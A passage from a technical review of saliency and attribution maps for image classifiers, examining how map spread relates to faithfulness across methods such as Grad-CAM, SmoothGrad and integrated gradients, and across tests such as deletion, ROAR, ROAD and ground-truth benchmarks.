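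The difference between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM also disappears for many common networks. ResNets average each feature map over all positions before their dense layer, so the gradient is the same at every position in a map and the two methods produce identical maps at the last convolutional layer. *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, 2024) compared four CAM methods on ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNetV3, and found that Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM gave very similar results.

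Draelos and Carin therefore compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps on a modified ResNet-34 without the averaging layer. Crowd workers looked at 250 pairs of maps, each pair for the same image and class. For 16 of 20 classes, they judged Grad-CAM's map larger more often than HiResCAM's. For dogs, 71% of the answers were Grad-CAM and 14% were HiResCAM. For potted plants, 22% were Grad-CAM and 68% were HiResCAM, so removing Grad-CAM's gradient averaging does not always narrow a map.

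Grad-CAM's maps also matched the objects' outlines slightly better, with an average overlap (intersection over union) of 31.8% against 29.1% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin warn against using this overlap to judge explanations. A classifier may recognise a train by its tracks, and a faithful map would then have to mark the tracks.

### Stretching a coarse grid

Like Grad-CAM, the other CAM methods enlarge a coarse grid of scores. ResNet's last feature map has 7 by 7 cells, so in a 224-pixel image each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose only one cell, near the centre, has a score. If we enlarged that cell without smoothing, it would cover 1,024 pixels, or 2% of the image. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, makes the score fall gradually to zero at the centres of the neighbouring cells, which spreads it over about 4,100 pixels, or 8% of the image. Interpolation therefore raises the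 DI from 2.0 to 4.2 and the effective number of pixels from 1,024 to about 2,780.

A CAM map of a small object can therefore be much wider than the object, however good the weighting is. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an object must cover about four cells before the map's peak reliably falls inside it. On a 7 by 7 grid, that is 8% of the image, and most of the brain tumours in the paper's tests are smaller. The paper recommends combining the last layer with an earlier one that has a finer grid. This raised the share of maps whose peak fell on the object by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and 1 point for the largest.

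The weighting still matters on a given grid. For each brain scan, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues divided the share of the total score inside the tumour by the tumour's share of the image, so a uniform map would get 1. With the same network and layer, the median ratio was 1.65 for Grad-CAM, 2.02 for HiResCAM and 2.19 for their own method. A higher ratio indicates a more faithful map only if the network relies on the tumour.

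### Noise and smoothing

Plain gradients have full resolution but are noisy. Small irregularities in the network's response give scores to pixels that provide little evidence, and these scores can dominate a measure of spread. Suppose 100 of a map's 10,000 pixels have a score of 1 and the rest have 0.05. The faint pixels would look almost black on a heatmap, but together they hold 83% of the total score, and they raise the DI to 84, from the 1 it would be if they scored zero. A map made of the absolute values of normally distributed noise has a DI of about 59.

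This noise arises even though the gradient correctly describes the effect of a tiny change to the image, because that effect may be very different in an almost identical image. SmoothGrad evens out these differences by averaging the gradients for noisy copies of the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that this average is exactly the gradient of another model, whose output for an image is the original model's average output over such copies. A SmoothGrad map may therefore explain this smoothed model faithfully and the original less faithfully.

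Even this holds only if the gradients keep their signs when they are averaged. If a pixel's gradient is +0.5 on half of the noisy copies and −0.5 on the other half, the signed average is 0, while the average of the absolute values is 0.5. Much of the noise cancels if absolute values are taken after averaging, but taking them before averaging leaves the noise as a faint score across the image.

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained two ResNet-50s on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared the networks' maps of the same test images. Of the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each plain gradient map, only about 57 were the same for both networks. Smoothing raised this to about 109. They also proved that adding more noise lowers the limit on how much a map can depend on the particular training images, but raises the limit on how far the smoothed map can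 depart from the original.

They call this a trade-off between stability and fidelity, where "fidelity" means closeness to the unsmoothed map. The experiment did not measure faithfulness to the model. They advise smoothing less when looking for the cause of a particular network's mistake, and more when using networks to discover general patterns in the data.

Grad-CAM maps of the two networks were much more alike than plain gradient maps, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.87 compared with 0.16. Yet the Grad-CAM maps shared only about 99 of their top 500 pixels. Large smooth patches can look similar even when their strongest points are in different places.

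A narrow map can also be noisy. Myana and colleagues found that IDGI's maps, the narrowest in the table above, matched the outlines of objects poorly. They attribute the narrowness to a few isolated pixels with extreme gradients.

### Baselines, signs and scaling

Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline, so a black baseline gives black pixels no score. If 60% of a brain scan is black, the DI cannot exceed 40, even if the network uses the black area to find the outline of the head. A white baseline would allow black pixels to score but give white pixels no score. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods, describes the black baseline as standard practice and leaves its effects to future work.

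Myana and colleagues tested twelve baselines with ERIG, which does not multiply by the difference from the baseline. They measured how well the maps matched object outlines but did not report the spread. Replacing the black baseline with random noise lowered the overlap from 0.132 to 0.032 on EVA-02, but only from 0.162 to 0.158 on ResNet101. The choice of baseline can therefore affect one network's maps much more than another's, so using the same baseline for both does not guarantee a fair comparison.

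The treatment of signs also affects the spread. A colour pixel has three scores, one per channel. If they are +0.6, −0.6 and 0, adding them gives 0, adding their absolute values gives 1.2, and keeping the largest absolute value gives 0.6. The pixel disappears from the map in the first case and counts towards the spread in the other two.

Software usually rescales a map before displaying it. Dividing every score by the maximum does not change the Gini coefficient or the entropy, because each pixel's share of the total stays the same. But it makes the brightest point equally bright in every map, however weak the evidence, and it makes the visible area depend on a single pixel. Suppose 500 pixels score 1 and the rest score 0. All 500 exceed a threshold of 15% of the maximum. If noise raises one of them to 10, the threshold rises from 0.15 to 1.5, and only that pixel exceeds it.

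Many programs also subtract the minimum first so that the scores run from 0 to 1, and this changes the shares. The four-pixel map (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), and its DI falls from 55 to 25. The signed map (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) becomes (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5), which gives 0 to the pixel that lowered the output and 0.5 to each of the two that had no effect. Its DI is 62.5, compared with 50 if we take absolute values.

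### What the parameter-randomisation check can detect

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a simple test of whether a map depends on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the image, and compared the new maps with the original. If the map hardly changes, it cannot explain what the network learned.

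In a test that randomized Inception v3's layers in 17 stages, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed clearly. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random.

The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the pixel scores kept their signs. With absolute values, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the order of the scores stayed similar. With signs, the correlation with the original order dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues explain that multiplying by the input preserves the shape of the image. In a picture of a white digit on black, only the digit's pixels can have nonzero scores, whatever the network does. The spread of such a map may therefore depend more on the picture than on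 the network.

Failing the check is not always conclusive, because the outcome depends on the data as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed.

Passing this test does not show that a map has the right extent. Grad-CAM passes but still marks pixels that the masked VGG cannot use. It computes the scores for those pixels from the feature maps and the averaged weights. Both change when the network's weights change, so the false marks change along with the rest of the map.

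Rank correlation, one of the check's main measures, cannot detect a change in spread because it compares only the order of the pixels. Squaring every score in a map of positive values makes the map more concentrated but keeps that order, so the original and squared maps get the same result.

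## Do pixel-removal tests favour wide maps or narrow ones?

Most faithfulness tests for images assume that removing a faithful map's highest-scoring pixels should change the model's output more than removing other pixels. The common versions use only the order of the scores, so two maps with very different spreads can get identical results.

### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two such tests. One of them, deletion, starts with the full image. The tester ranks the pixels by their score in the map, replaces the top few with a constant colour, runs the classifier again and records the probability of the class it originally predicted. The tester then repeats this with the next pixels in the ranking until none are left. The deletion score is the area under the curve of that probability against the share of pixels removed. A good map makes the probability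 drop early, so a lower score is better.

Insertion instead starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the sharp pixels from the highest ranked to the lowest. The probability should rise quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better.

The insertion test starts from a blurred image because, on a plain canvas, the classifier might mistake an oval group of restored pixels for a balloon. The deletion test replaces pixels with a plain colour because a good classifier can often fill in the missing detail of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

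Suppose a classifier's output is the sum of contributions from four pixels (0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1), and a map reports them exactly. Deletion lowers the output from 1 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. With straight lines between these points, the area under the curve is 0.275. Insertion raises the output from 0 to 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, which gives an area of 0.725.

### Same order, different spread

Squaring this map's scores and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about (0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) and lowers the diffusion index (DI) from 55 to about 31. Taking square roots instead raises it to about 78. Neither change reorders the pixels, so the deletion score stays at 0.275 and the insertion score at 0.725. Only the original map reports the contributions correctly, but all three maps get the same test scores. Anyone can therefore widen or narrow a map of positive scores without changing its measured faithfulness.

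Pixel-removal tests use only the order in which a map ranks features, so a model with ten input features has 10! = 3,628,800 distinct explanations under these tests. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, used this property to test every possible explanation of a small model. They also suggest comparing a map's result with that of its reverse, in which the top-ranked feature receives the lowest score, the second-ranked the second-lowest, and so on. The reversed map contains the same numbers, so it has the same spread, but its ranking is as different as possible. Measured faithfulness can therefore change while spread stays fixed, and spread can change without affecting measured faithfulness if the ranking stays the same.

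Some other tests do use the scores themselves. Bhatt and colleagues correlate the sum of the removed features' scores with the fall in the model's output, so squaring a map's scores can change their result.

### Why wide evidence gives a shallow curve

The deletion score also depends on how widely the evidence itself extends. If the output is a sum of non-negative pixel contributions, as in the example, a map that ranks them correctly has the score

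deletion area = (1 − G)/2 = DI/200

Here G and DI describe the true contributions, whatever values the map shows. For the four pixels, the formula gives 55/200 = 0.275. It holds because deleting the largest contributions first leaves the sum of the smallest ones at each step. Plotting that sum gives the Lorenz curve, from which economists calculate the Gini coefficient.

A perfect map has a deletion score of 0.05 if the network uses a tenth of the pixels equally, and 0.5 if it uses all of them equally. In the second case, every other map also scores 0.5, because the order of removal makes no difference. A texture that fills the image can therefore produce a shallow curve even when the map is right. Redundancy makes the curve even shallower. The classifier described earlier, which needs any 10 of 100 dog-like pixels, gives the same answer until 91 of them are removed, in any order. Comparing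 deletion scores between networks or images therefore partly measures how concentrated their evidence is. Comparing two maps of the same prediction avoids this problem.

Deletion and insertion tests can favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the grid on which its method computed maps for one network, MobileNetV2, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Sharper maps scored better on deletion, while more spread-out maps scored better on insertion. The paper attributes this to insertion starting far from the original image, where secondary evidence from a wider map is useful. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) adds that the first few steps largely determine both scores. A map that ranks a few decisive pixels first does very well on deletion, even if it ranks all the others badly.

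### Lost information or unfamiliar images?

As with the replaced patches in super-resolution, the output may fall either because the network has lost information or because the altered image is unlike its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar, since the remaining pixels still contained enough information to classify most of the photographs.

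ROAR (remove and retrain) removes the pixels that a map ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. A map counts as better if the new network does worse. The experiments used several shares of removed pixels, with five training runs for each. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking. Two methods that combine the gradients of noisy copies, VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging, did far better.

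Squaring alone moved the plain methods from worse than random to slightly better. Squaring kept the pixels in the same order in the four-pixel example because all the scores there are positive. It can change the order when a map has negative scores. For example, −0.5 becomes 0.25 and can move from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new network may use different evidence from the network that the map explains. Hooker and colleagues give an artificial example in which only four of 16 features contained information about the label, but all 16 shared a source of noise. When they removed the 12 uninformative features first, the accuracy of the original linear model fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until the informative features began to be removed. The original model could use the 12 features to cancel the shared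 noise, so it did depend on them, although Hooker and colleagues take the result as a failure of testing without retraining. ROAR shows which features the task needs, and these can differ from the features a particular model uses.

The holes can also give away the answer. Suppose that the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map removes the object, but the position of the hole still reveals the class, so a retrained network remains accurate and the map looks bad. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* expresses the problem in terms of mutual information, I, the amount that one variable reveals about another:

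I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here x′ is the altered image, C the class and M the mask that marks the removed pixels. The left side determines the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The test should measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information the mask reveals about the class, and the third offsets it. If filling the removed pixels with a constant colour makes the mask visible, the third term is zero and no longer offsets the second.

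The paper's own test, ROAD (remove and debias), estimates the removed pixels from their neighbours and adds a little noise, which makes the mask hard to detect. The altered images also look more natural, so ROAD can use the original network without retraining it, which cuts computation by up to 99%.

### A preference for smooth maps

ROAR and ROAD also have a bias, which depends more on the arrangement of the removed pixels than on their number. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) ran ROAR with two pixel rankings that don't depend on the network. One removed random scattered pixels, and the other removed a random rectangle of the same area. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

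| Share of pixels removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels (%) | Accuracy, one rectangle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
| 30% | 72.69 | 43.84 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 70% | 67.72 | 17.05 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

The two selections in each row have the same DI when treated as maps of ones and zeros, but the rectangle is a much better explanation by ROAR's standard. This is probably because neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can infer a scattered missing pixel from those around it but cannot recover the middle of a large hole.

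Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps without using the network or the image. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, this cannot add information about the network, yet the blurred maps did better in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. Across attribution methods, the roughness of the unblurred maps explained 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) likewise reports that smoothing its own method's maps brought their ROAR results up to those of Grad-CAM, which had done slightly better.

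ROAR and ROAD favour smooth pixel rankings, which can belong to wide or narrow maps. Blurring a map of non-negative scores smooths its ranking and also makes it wider, because each new score is an average over neighbouring pixels. In this sense, the tests favour wide maps. But raising the blurred scores to the tenth power would concentrate them again without changing their order or the test result.

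### Sharper maps of tree bark

*BarkNet-Lite* (Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) compares Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps for a small network that recognises 20 tree species by their bark. It describes the Grad-CAM++ maps as sharper, but Grad-CAM did better on all four measures over 200 photographs.

| Measure | Random ranking | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.342 | 0.306 | 0.298 |
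| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.354 | 0.454 | 0.476 |
| Average drop in confidence (lower is better) | – | 35.21% | 6.64% |
| Images with higher confidence (higher is better) | – | 10.00% | 36.00% |

The deletion scores differ by only 0.008, while Grad-CAM's score had a standard deviation of 0.154. The methods differ far more on the two confidence measures. These record how the network's confidence changes when its input is the image multiplied by the map, so they depend on the values of the map's pixel scores and favour wide maps. A map with the maximum score everywhere would leave the image unchanged and cause no drop in confidence. The study is a good counterexample to the idea that sharper maps are more faithful, but only weak evidence that wider ones are.

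Both kinds of maps do only modestly better than the random ranking in the deletion test. Ali and colleagues attribute the small margin to the task, since the evidence in bark extends across the trunk. Their explanation fits the formula above, but a poor map would also score close to a random one, and the deletion curve cannot show which explanation is right.

### Pruned networks

Pruning removes a network's least important weights. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) expected pruning to make attribution maps more concentrated and more faithful. They pruned 10% to 20% of the weights in traffic-sign classifiers, then measured the maps' concentration with the Gini coefficient and their faithfulness with ROAD curves.

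With VGG-16 on American signs, pruning after training changed the Gini coefficient by at most 0.01. Pruning before training lowered it by 0.04 to 0.25, so the maps became wider. Most of the pruned networks had steeper ROAD curves than the unpruned one, which counts as greater faithfulness. For SmoothGrad, the networks pruned before training had the steepest curves, and their maps had a DI 5 to 21 points higher than the unpruned network's. On German signs, adversarial training raised the Gini coefficient of the gradient maps by 0.03, but these maps were the least faithful by ROAD.

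Suwal and colleagues still consider the pruned networks' maps visually clearer, and conclude that pruning directs attribution to more relevant features without concentrating it overall. The ROAD results need caution because they compare different networks. A network that is very sensitive to altered images has a steep curve even if its map is poor. Comparing each curve with one from random pixel removal on the same network would help separate this sensitivity from the quality of the map.

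A second study, *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (Suwal, Clifford and colleagues, 2025), pruned a ResNet-18 by up to 70% and fine-tuned it after each round. It used ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy stayed between 83.08% and 85.58%, so differences in accuracy matter less here.

For plain gradients, both measures rose at first, the Gini coefficient until about 10% pruning and the ROAD score until 20%. For integrated gradients, the Gini coefficient peaked at about 20% pruning, where the ROAD curve was almost the same as for the unpruned network. The ROAD score was highest at 50% to 70% pruning, where the maps looked noisier. The relation between concentration and measured faithfulness therefore depended on the attribution method, even within one series of networks.

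### Six methods on the same networks

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution methods on the same network, so differences between networks don't affect the comparison. Its own method, also called H-Sets, scores groups of pixels that jointly affect the output. The table shows two of the paper's eight combinations of network and dataset. Here, ROAD is the area above the accuracy curve, so higher is better.

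| Method | Gini, MobileNet on ImageNet | ROAD, MobileNet on ImageNet | Gini, VGG on birds (CUB) | ROAD, VGG on birds (CUB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| CAFO | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| CASO | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Archipelago | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| MoXI | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| H-Sets | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

On ImageNet, the correlation between Gini coefficient and ROAD score is 0.91 for MobileNet and between 0.51 and 0.71 for the other three networks. On the bird photographs, it is −0.10 for VGG and between 0.02 and 0.68 for the other three. Archipelago has the worst ROAD score on the bird photographs and H-Sets the best, though their Gini coefficients are nearly the same. With only six methods, even a correlation of 0.71 could be due to chance. H-Sets, which has the best ROAD score for every network and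 dataset, also accounts for some of the agreement. Leaving it out changes the correlation for ResNet on ImageNet from 0.63 to −0.19.

Across these figures and the pruning and bark results, there is no stable correlation between concentration and measured faithfulness. The correlation is often positive in the ImageNet comparisons, but it can disappear or reverse with a different network, dataset or attribution method.

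Mehrotra and colleagues also varied the width of their own maps. Raising the maximum size of each pixel group from 250 to 5,000 lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.99 to 0.85 for MobileNet on ImageNet, equivalent to a rise in DI from 1 to 15. The ROAD score fell only from 0.42 to 0.37, and it did not fall steadily, since it was 0.37 at a maximum group size of 2,000 and 0.39 at 3,000.

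## What happens when the pixels that matter are known in advance?

Pixel-removal tests are indirect because nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained network uses. Researchers can get around this by building a network or a dataset in which they control the answer, which they call the ground truth. But the term can refer to three different sets of pixels:

- Usable pixels can affect the model's output. They depend on the network's connections.
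- Label pixels are statistically related to the correct answer. They depend on the data, and they exist before anyone trains a model.
- Outlined pixels are the ones that a person has marked as part of the object.

Suppose a network recognises ships by the water around them. In a photograph of a ship at sea, every pixel may be usable. The label pixels include both the ship and the water, because most photographs of ships contain water, while the outline contains only the ship. A map that marks only the water is faithful to this network and consists entirely of label pixels, but it lies outside the outline. Fel calls agreement with human annotations plausibility, and it shows only whether a map looks right to a person. Usable pixels are closer to what faithfulness requires, but they set only an upper limit, because a network may ignore many of the pixels it is connected to.

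### A pixel that matters without carrying the label

Usable pixels and label pixels can differ even in an image of two pixels. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, explain this with an example based on earlier work by Haufe and colleagues (2014). Pixel 1 contains a signal s, which is the value to predict, plus a distractor z, which is unrelated to the signal. Pixel 2 contains only the distractor:

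x₁ = s + z

x₂ = z

The best model subtracts one pixel from the other:

f(x) = x₁ − x₂ = s

Pixel 2 alone carries no information about s, but the two pixels together predict s exactly. If s and z have equal variance, pixel 1 alone explains only half of the variance in s. Statisticians call a variable like pixel 2 a suppressor.

If s is 3 and z is 2, the pixels have the values 5 and 2. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives them scores of 5 and −2, which add up to the output of 3. The diffusion index (DI) of this map is 79, while a map of the label pixels alone would have a DI of 50. The wider map describes the model correctly, but it would mislead anyone using it to find the pixels related to the label.

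The suppressor can even get the higher score. In the general version of the example, x₁ = as + bz and x₂ = cz, and the best weights are 1/a for pixel 1 and −b/(ac) for pixel 2. If the distractor is a quarter as strong in pixel 2 as in pixel 1, pixel 2's weight is four times as large. A plain gradient map then places 80% of its total on pixel 2, which is unrelated to the label.

Wilming and colleagues describe a medical case. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease but has a different normal level in men and women, who get the disease equally often. A model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex. A faithful explanation would then list sex as important, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) suggests that parts of a photograph's background could act as suppressors, like sex in this example, by revealing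 the general lighting conditions.

One way to remove suppressors from a map is to score each pixel by its covariance with the model's output. In the two-pixel example, if s and z each have a variance of 1, the covariance is 1 for pixel 1 and 0 for pixel 2. This map, called the activation pattern, correctly marks the label pixel. But it leaves out pixel 2, even though changing that pixel would change the prediction.

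Wilming and colleagues extended the example to noisy images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal was in the upper left and lower left corners, and the distractor was in the upper left and upper right. They made 100 datasets of 1,000 images each and trained linear classifiers, which reached nearly perfect accuracy when the signal was strongest. They measured how well each map separated the signal pixels from the others using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen other pixel. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

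The activation pattern and three related methods came close to a perfect score. LIME, which fits a linear model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of an input, levelled off at about 0.6. So did two methods that shuffle a pixel's values between images and measure the loss of accuracy. Many of the methods marked the upper right corner, which contained only distractor, and some scored it much higher than the lower left corner, which contained only signal.

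Spread did not distinguish the good maps from the bad ones. The two shuffling methods and a third method, Anchors, produced the most concentrated maps, but these marked a few label pixels along with a few unrelated ones. The classifier's own weights produced some of the widest maps and also marked the distractor. Because the weights completely describe a linear classifier, a low score in this experiment is not evidence that a map is unfaithful.

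*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for the scores that popular methods give to two correlated features, one of which is a suppressor. Several methods cannot give the suppressor a score of zero. Those that can all use correlations in the training data as well as the model. The paper argues that this challenges the use of faithfulness metrics as a substitute for "correctness". That is fair if a correct map marks only the pixels associated with the label, but a developer looking for the cause of a network's mistake needs to see the suppressors too.

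More recent work tries to remove suppressors from maps of nonlinear networks. PatternLocal, the method introduced in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025), fits a simple linear model around each prediction and converts its weights into a pattern. On the XAI-TRIS images, where the positions of tetrominoes (shapes made of four blocks) determine which pixels are related to the label, it produced fewer false positives than the other methods tested. A false positive here is a marked pixel that is unrelated to the label, even if the network uses it.

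### Four images with separate outputs

To test faithfulness, researchers need to control what the network can use. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, started from an existing test, the grid pointing game. It joins four photographs of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid and asks how much of a map's positive score falls on the photograph of the class in question:

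L = (sum of positive scores in the right cell) / (sum of all positive scores)

A uniform map gets 0.25. In the ordinary version, the network sees the whole grid, so the other photographs can influence the score. In one grid with two kinds of dog, each dog's features affected the other's score. A map that marks both dogs may therefore be faithful, although the test counts marking the second dog as a mistake.

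Their own version, DiFull, processes each photograph separately and gives each one its own output. No pixel outside the correct cell can influence that cell's output, so any score there is certainly wrong. They also put the same class in the upper left and lower right cells, to catch methods that mark everything resembling the class. They made 2,000 maps per method for each of two networks, VGG11 and ResNet18.

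The plain gradient, integrated gradients and similar methods scored almost perfectly on DiFull, because the gradient is zero wherever there is no connection. Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class because of the same averaging step that made it mark the unseen region of the masked VGG16. If it divided its score equally between the two photographs, L would be 0.5. LayerCAM, a related method without this averaging step, did not have the problem.

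The results are very different on the ordinary grid. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, ran that test on ResNet-50 with 500 grids. The plain gradient placed 45% of its positive score in the right cell, integrated gradients 43% and Grad-CAM 82%. Their own method, WaFR, reached 92%. It masks large regions first and then divides those that change the output into smaller ones.

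The low figures for gradients could mean that the gradients are noisy or that the network really responds to the other photographs. Rao and colleagues have some evidence for noise. They heavily blurred the integrated-gradients maps of VGG11 but kept the signs, so positive and negative scores partly cancelled. The blurred maps located the right cell better than Grad-CAM did, as we would expect if much of the score in the other cells had no consistent sign.

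DiFull can detect extra pixels in a map but not missing ones. Each cell is 224 by 224 pixels, and a map gets a perfect score whether it marks one pixel in the right cell or all 50,176. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot judge scores inside the cell, because nobody knows which of those pixels the network uses.

### A network with weights set by hand

In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) avoided this problem by choosing every weight of a small convolutional network themselves. Each image contains a 3 by 3 arrangement of small patterns. The early layers detect the patterns, and the last layers combine them with logical rules, such as "this pattern is in the top left position". Brandt and colleagues could calculate how much each pixel contributed by following the rules backwards from the output.

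They score missing and surplus pixels separately. Let E(p) be the map's score for pixel p and T(p) the true contribution, both rescaled so that the largest absolute value is 1. If we ignore signs, the error at a pixel is

e(p) = | |E(p)| − |T(p)| |

and the two scores are

completeness = 1 − (average of e(p) over the pixels that contributed)

compactness = A / (A + B)

A is the sum of 1 − e(p) over the contributing pixels that the map marks. B is the sum of |E(p)| over the marked pixels that did not contribute. This completeness is unrelated to the integrated gradients property of the same name.

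Suppose only 4 of 100 pixels contribute to a prediction, and they contribute equally. A map that marks just one of them has a compactness of 1 and a completeness of 0.25. A map that marks all 100 pixels equally has a compactness of 0.04 and a completeness of 1. A benchmark that rewards concentration would score the first map higher, even though it misses three of the four pixels that matter.

The table shows results for eight of the 14 methods that Brandt and colleagues tested. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from altered copies of the image. RISE averages random masks, weighting each by the network's output for the masked image. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced RISE together with the deletion test.

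| Method | Compactness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Gradient times input | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Plain gradient | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| RISE | 0.01 | 0.66 |

The methods differ far more in compactness than in completeness, so the main problem with most of the bad maps here is that they mark too many pixels. Grad-CAM again marks every copy of a pattern, including copies in the wrong position, which the network's later layers do not use.

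Part of integrated gradients' lead may come from the experiment's design. Brandt and colleagues note that the method darkens the image, which suits classes defined by the presence of a pattern. A trained network also has many irregularities that a hand-built one lacks. The exact numbers are therefore a poor guide to how these methods would do on a photograph, but the experiment does show that surplus and missing pixels need separate scores.

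Brandt and colleagues also computed two scores from an earlier benchmark, CLEVR-XAI. The mass score is the share of a map's total that lies on the correct pixels. The rank score is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that are correct, where K is the number of correct pixels. The plain gradient had a rank score of 0.99 but a mass score of only 0.54, so its ranking was almost perfect even though nearly half of its total lay on incorrect pixels. The rank score could not show this because it ignores everything outside the top K pixels.

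### When either of two inputs is enough

Even in a fully known model, the correct number of pixels can be ambiguous. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, study classifiers trained on logical rules, where they can list every combination of inputs. They distinguish the minimal sets of relevant inputs, the smallest that are enough to derive the class, from the maximal set, which includes every input with relevant information.

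Consider a model that outputs 1 if at least one of two inputs is 1 (logical OR). The sizes of the two kinds of sets depend on the inputs:

| Inputs | Output | Size of a minimal set | Size of the maximal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

When both inputs are 1, either is enough, so a map that marks one and a map that marks both are each correct in one sense. With ten copies of the evidence, the correct number to mark could be anything from one to ten. Even a perfect attribution method would leave this ambiguity, because it comes from the question.

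Brandt and colleagues had the same problem when building their network. They divided the credit between all the active inputs of an OR, and left out some classes whose rules would have made the ground truth ambiguous. Some of their classes depend on a pattern being absent, like the last row of the table. They argue that a map should mark the places where the pattern could have been, but none of the 14 methods did so completely.

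To deal with the ambiguity, Schwenke and Atzmueller include inputs that are irrelevant by design and require only that none of these score higher than an input the class depends on. In their earlier experiments with such datasets, every method they analysed failed in at least some situations. Many also gave the irrelevant inputs scores above zero, or scores that varied a lot. Counting nonzero scores would therefore have overstated how many inputs mattered, even where the logic was clear.

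Redundant evidence is also a problem for the most recent methods. Danese and colleagues placed several copies of a target in an image and used a model that needed only one. WaFR found one of two copies in one example and one of four in another. With networks trained to detect the target, WaFR and three other methods found between 29% and 70% of the copies. Danese and colleagues count the missed copies as failures, but one copy would be enough for someone who wanted the smallest sufficient set.

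### Maps that ignore the image

Many benchmarks on real photographs still use outlined pixels. To test how informative the resulting scores are, Danese and colleagues included two maps that depend on neither the image nor the model. One is random, and the other, the centre map, is a bell curve in the middle of the image with a standard deviation of a quarter of the image's width.

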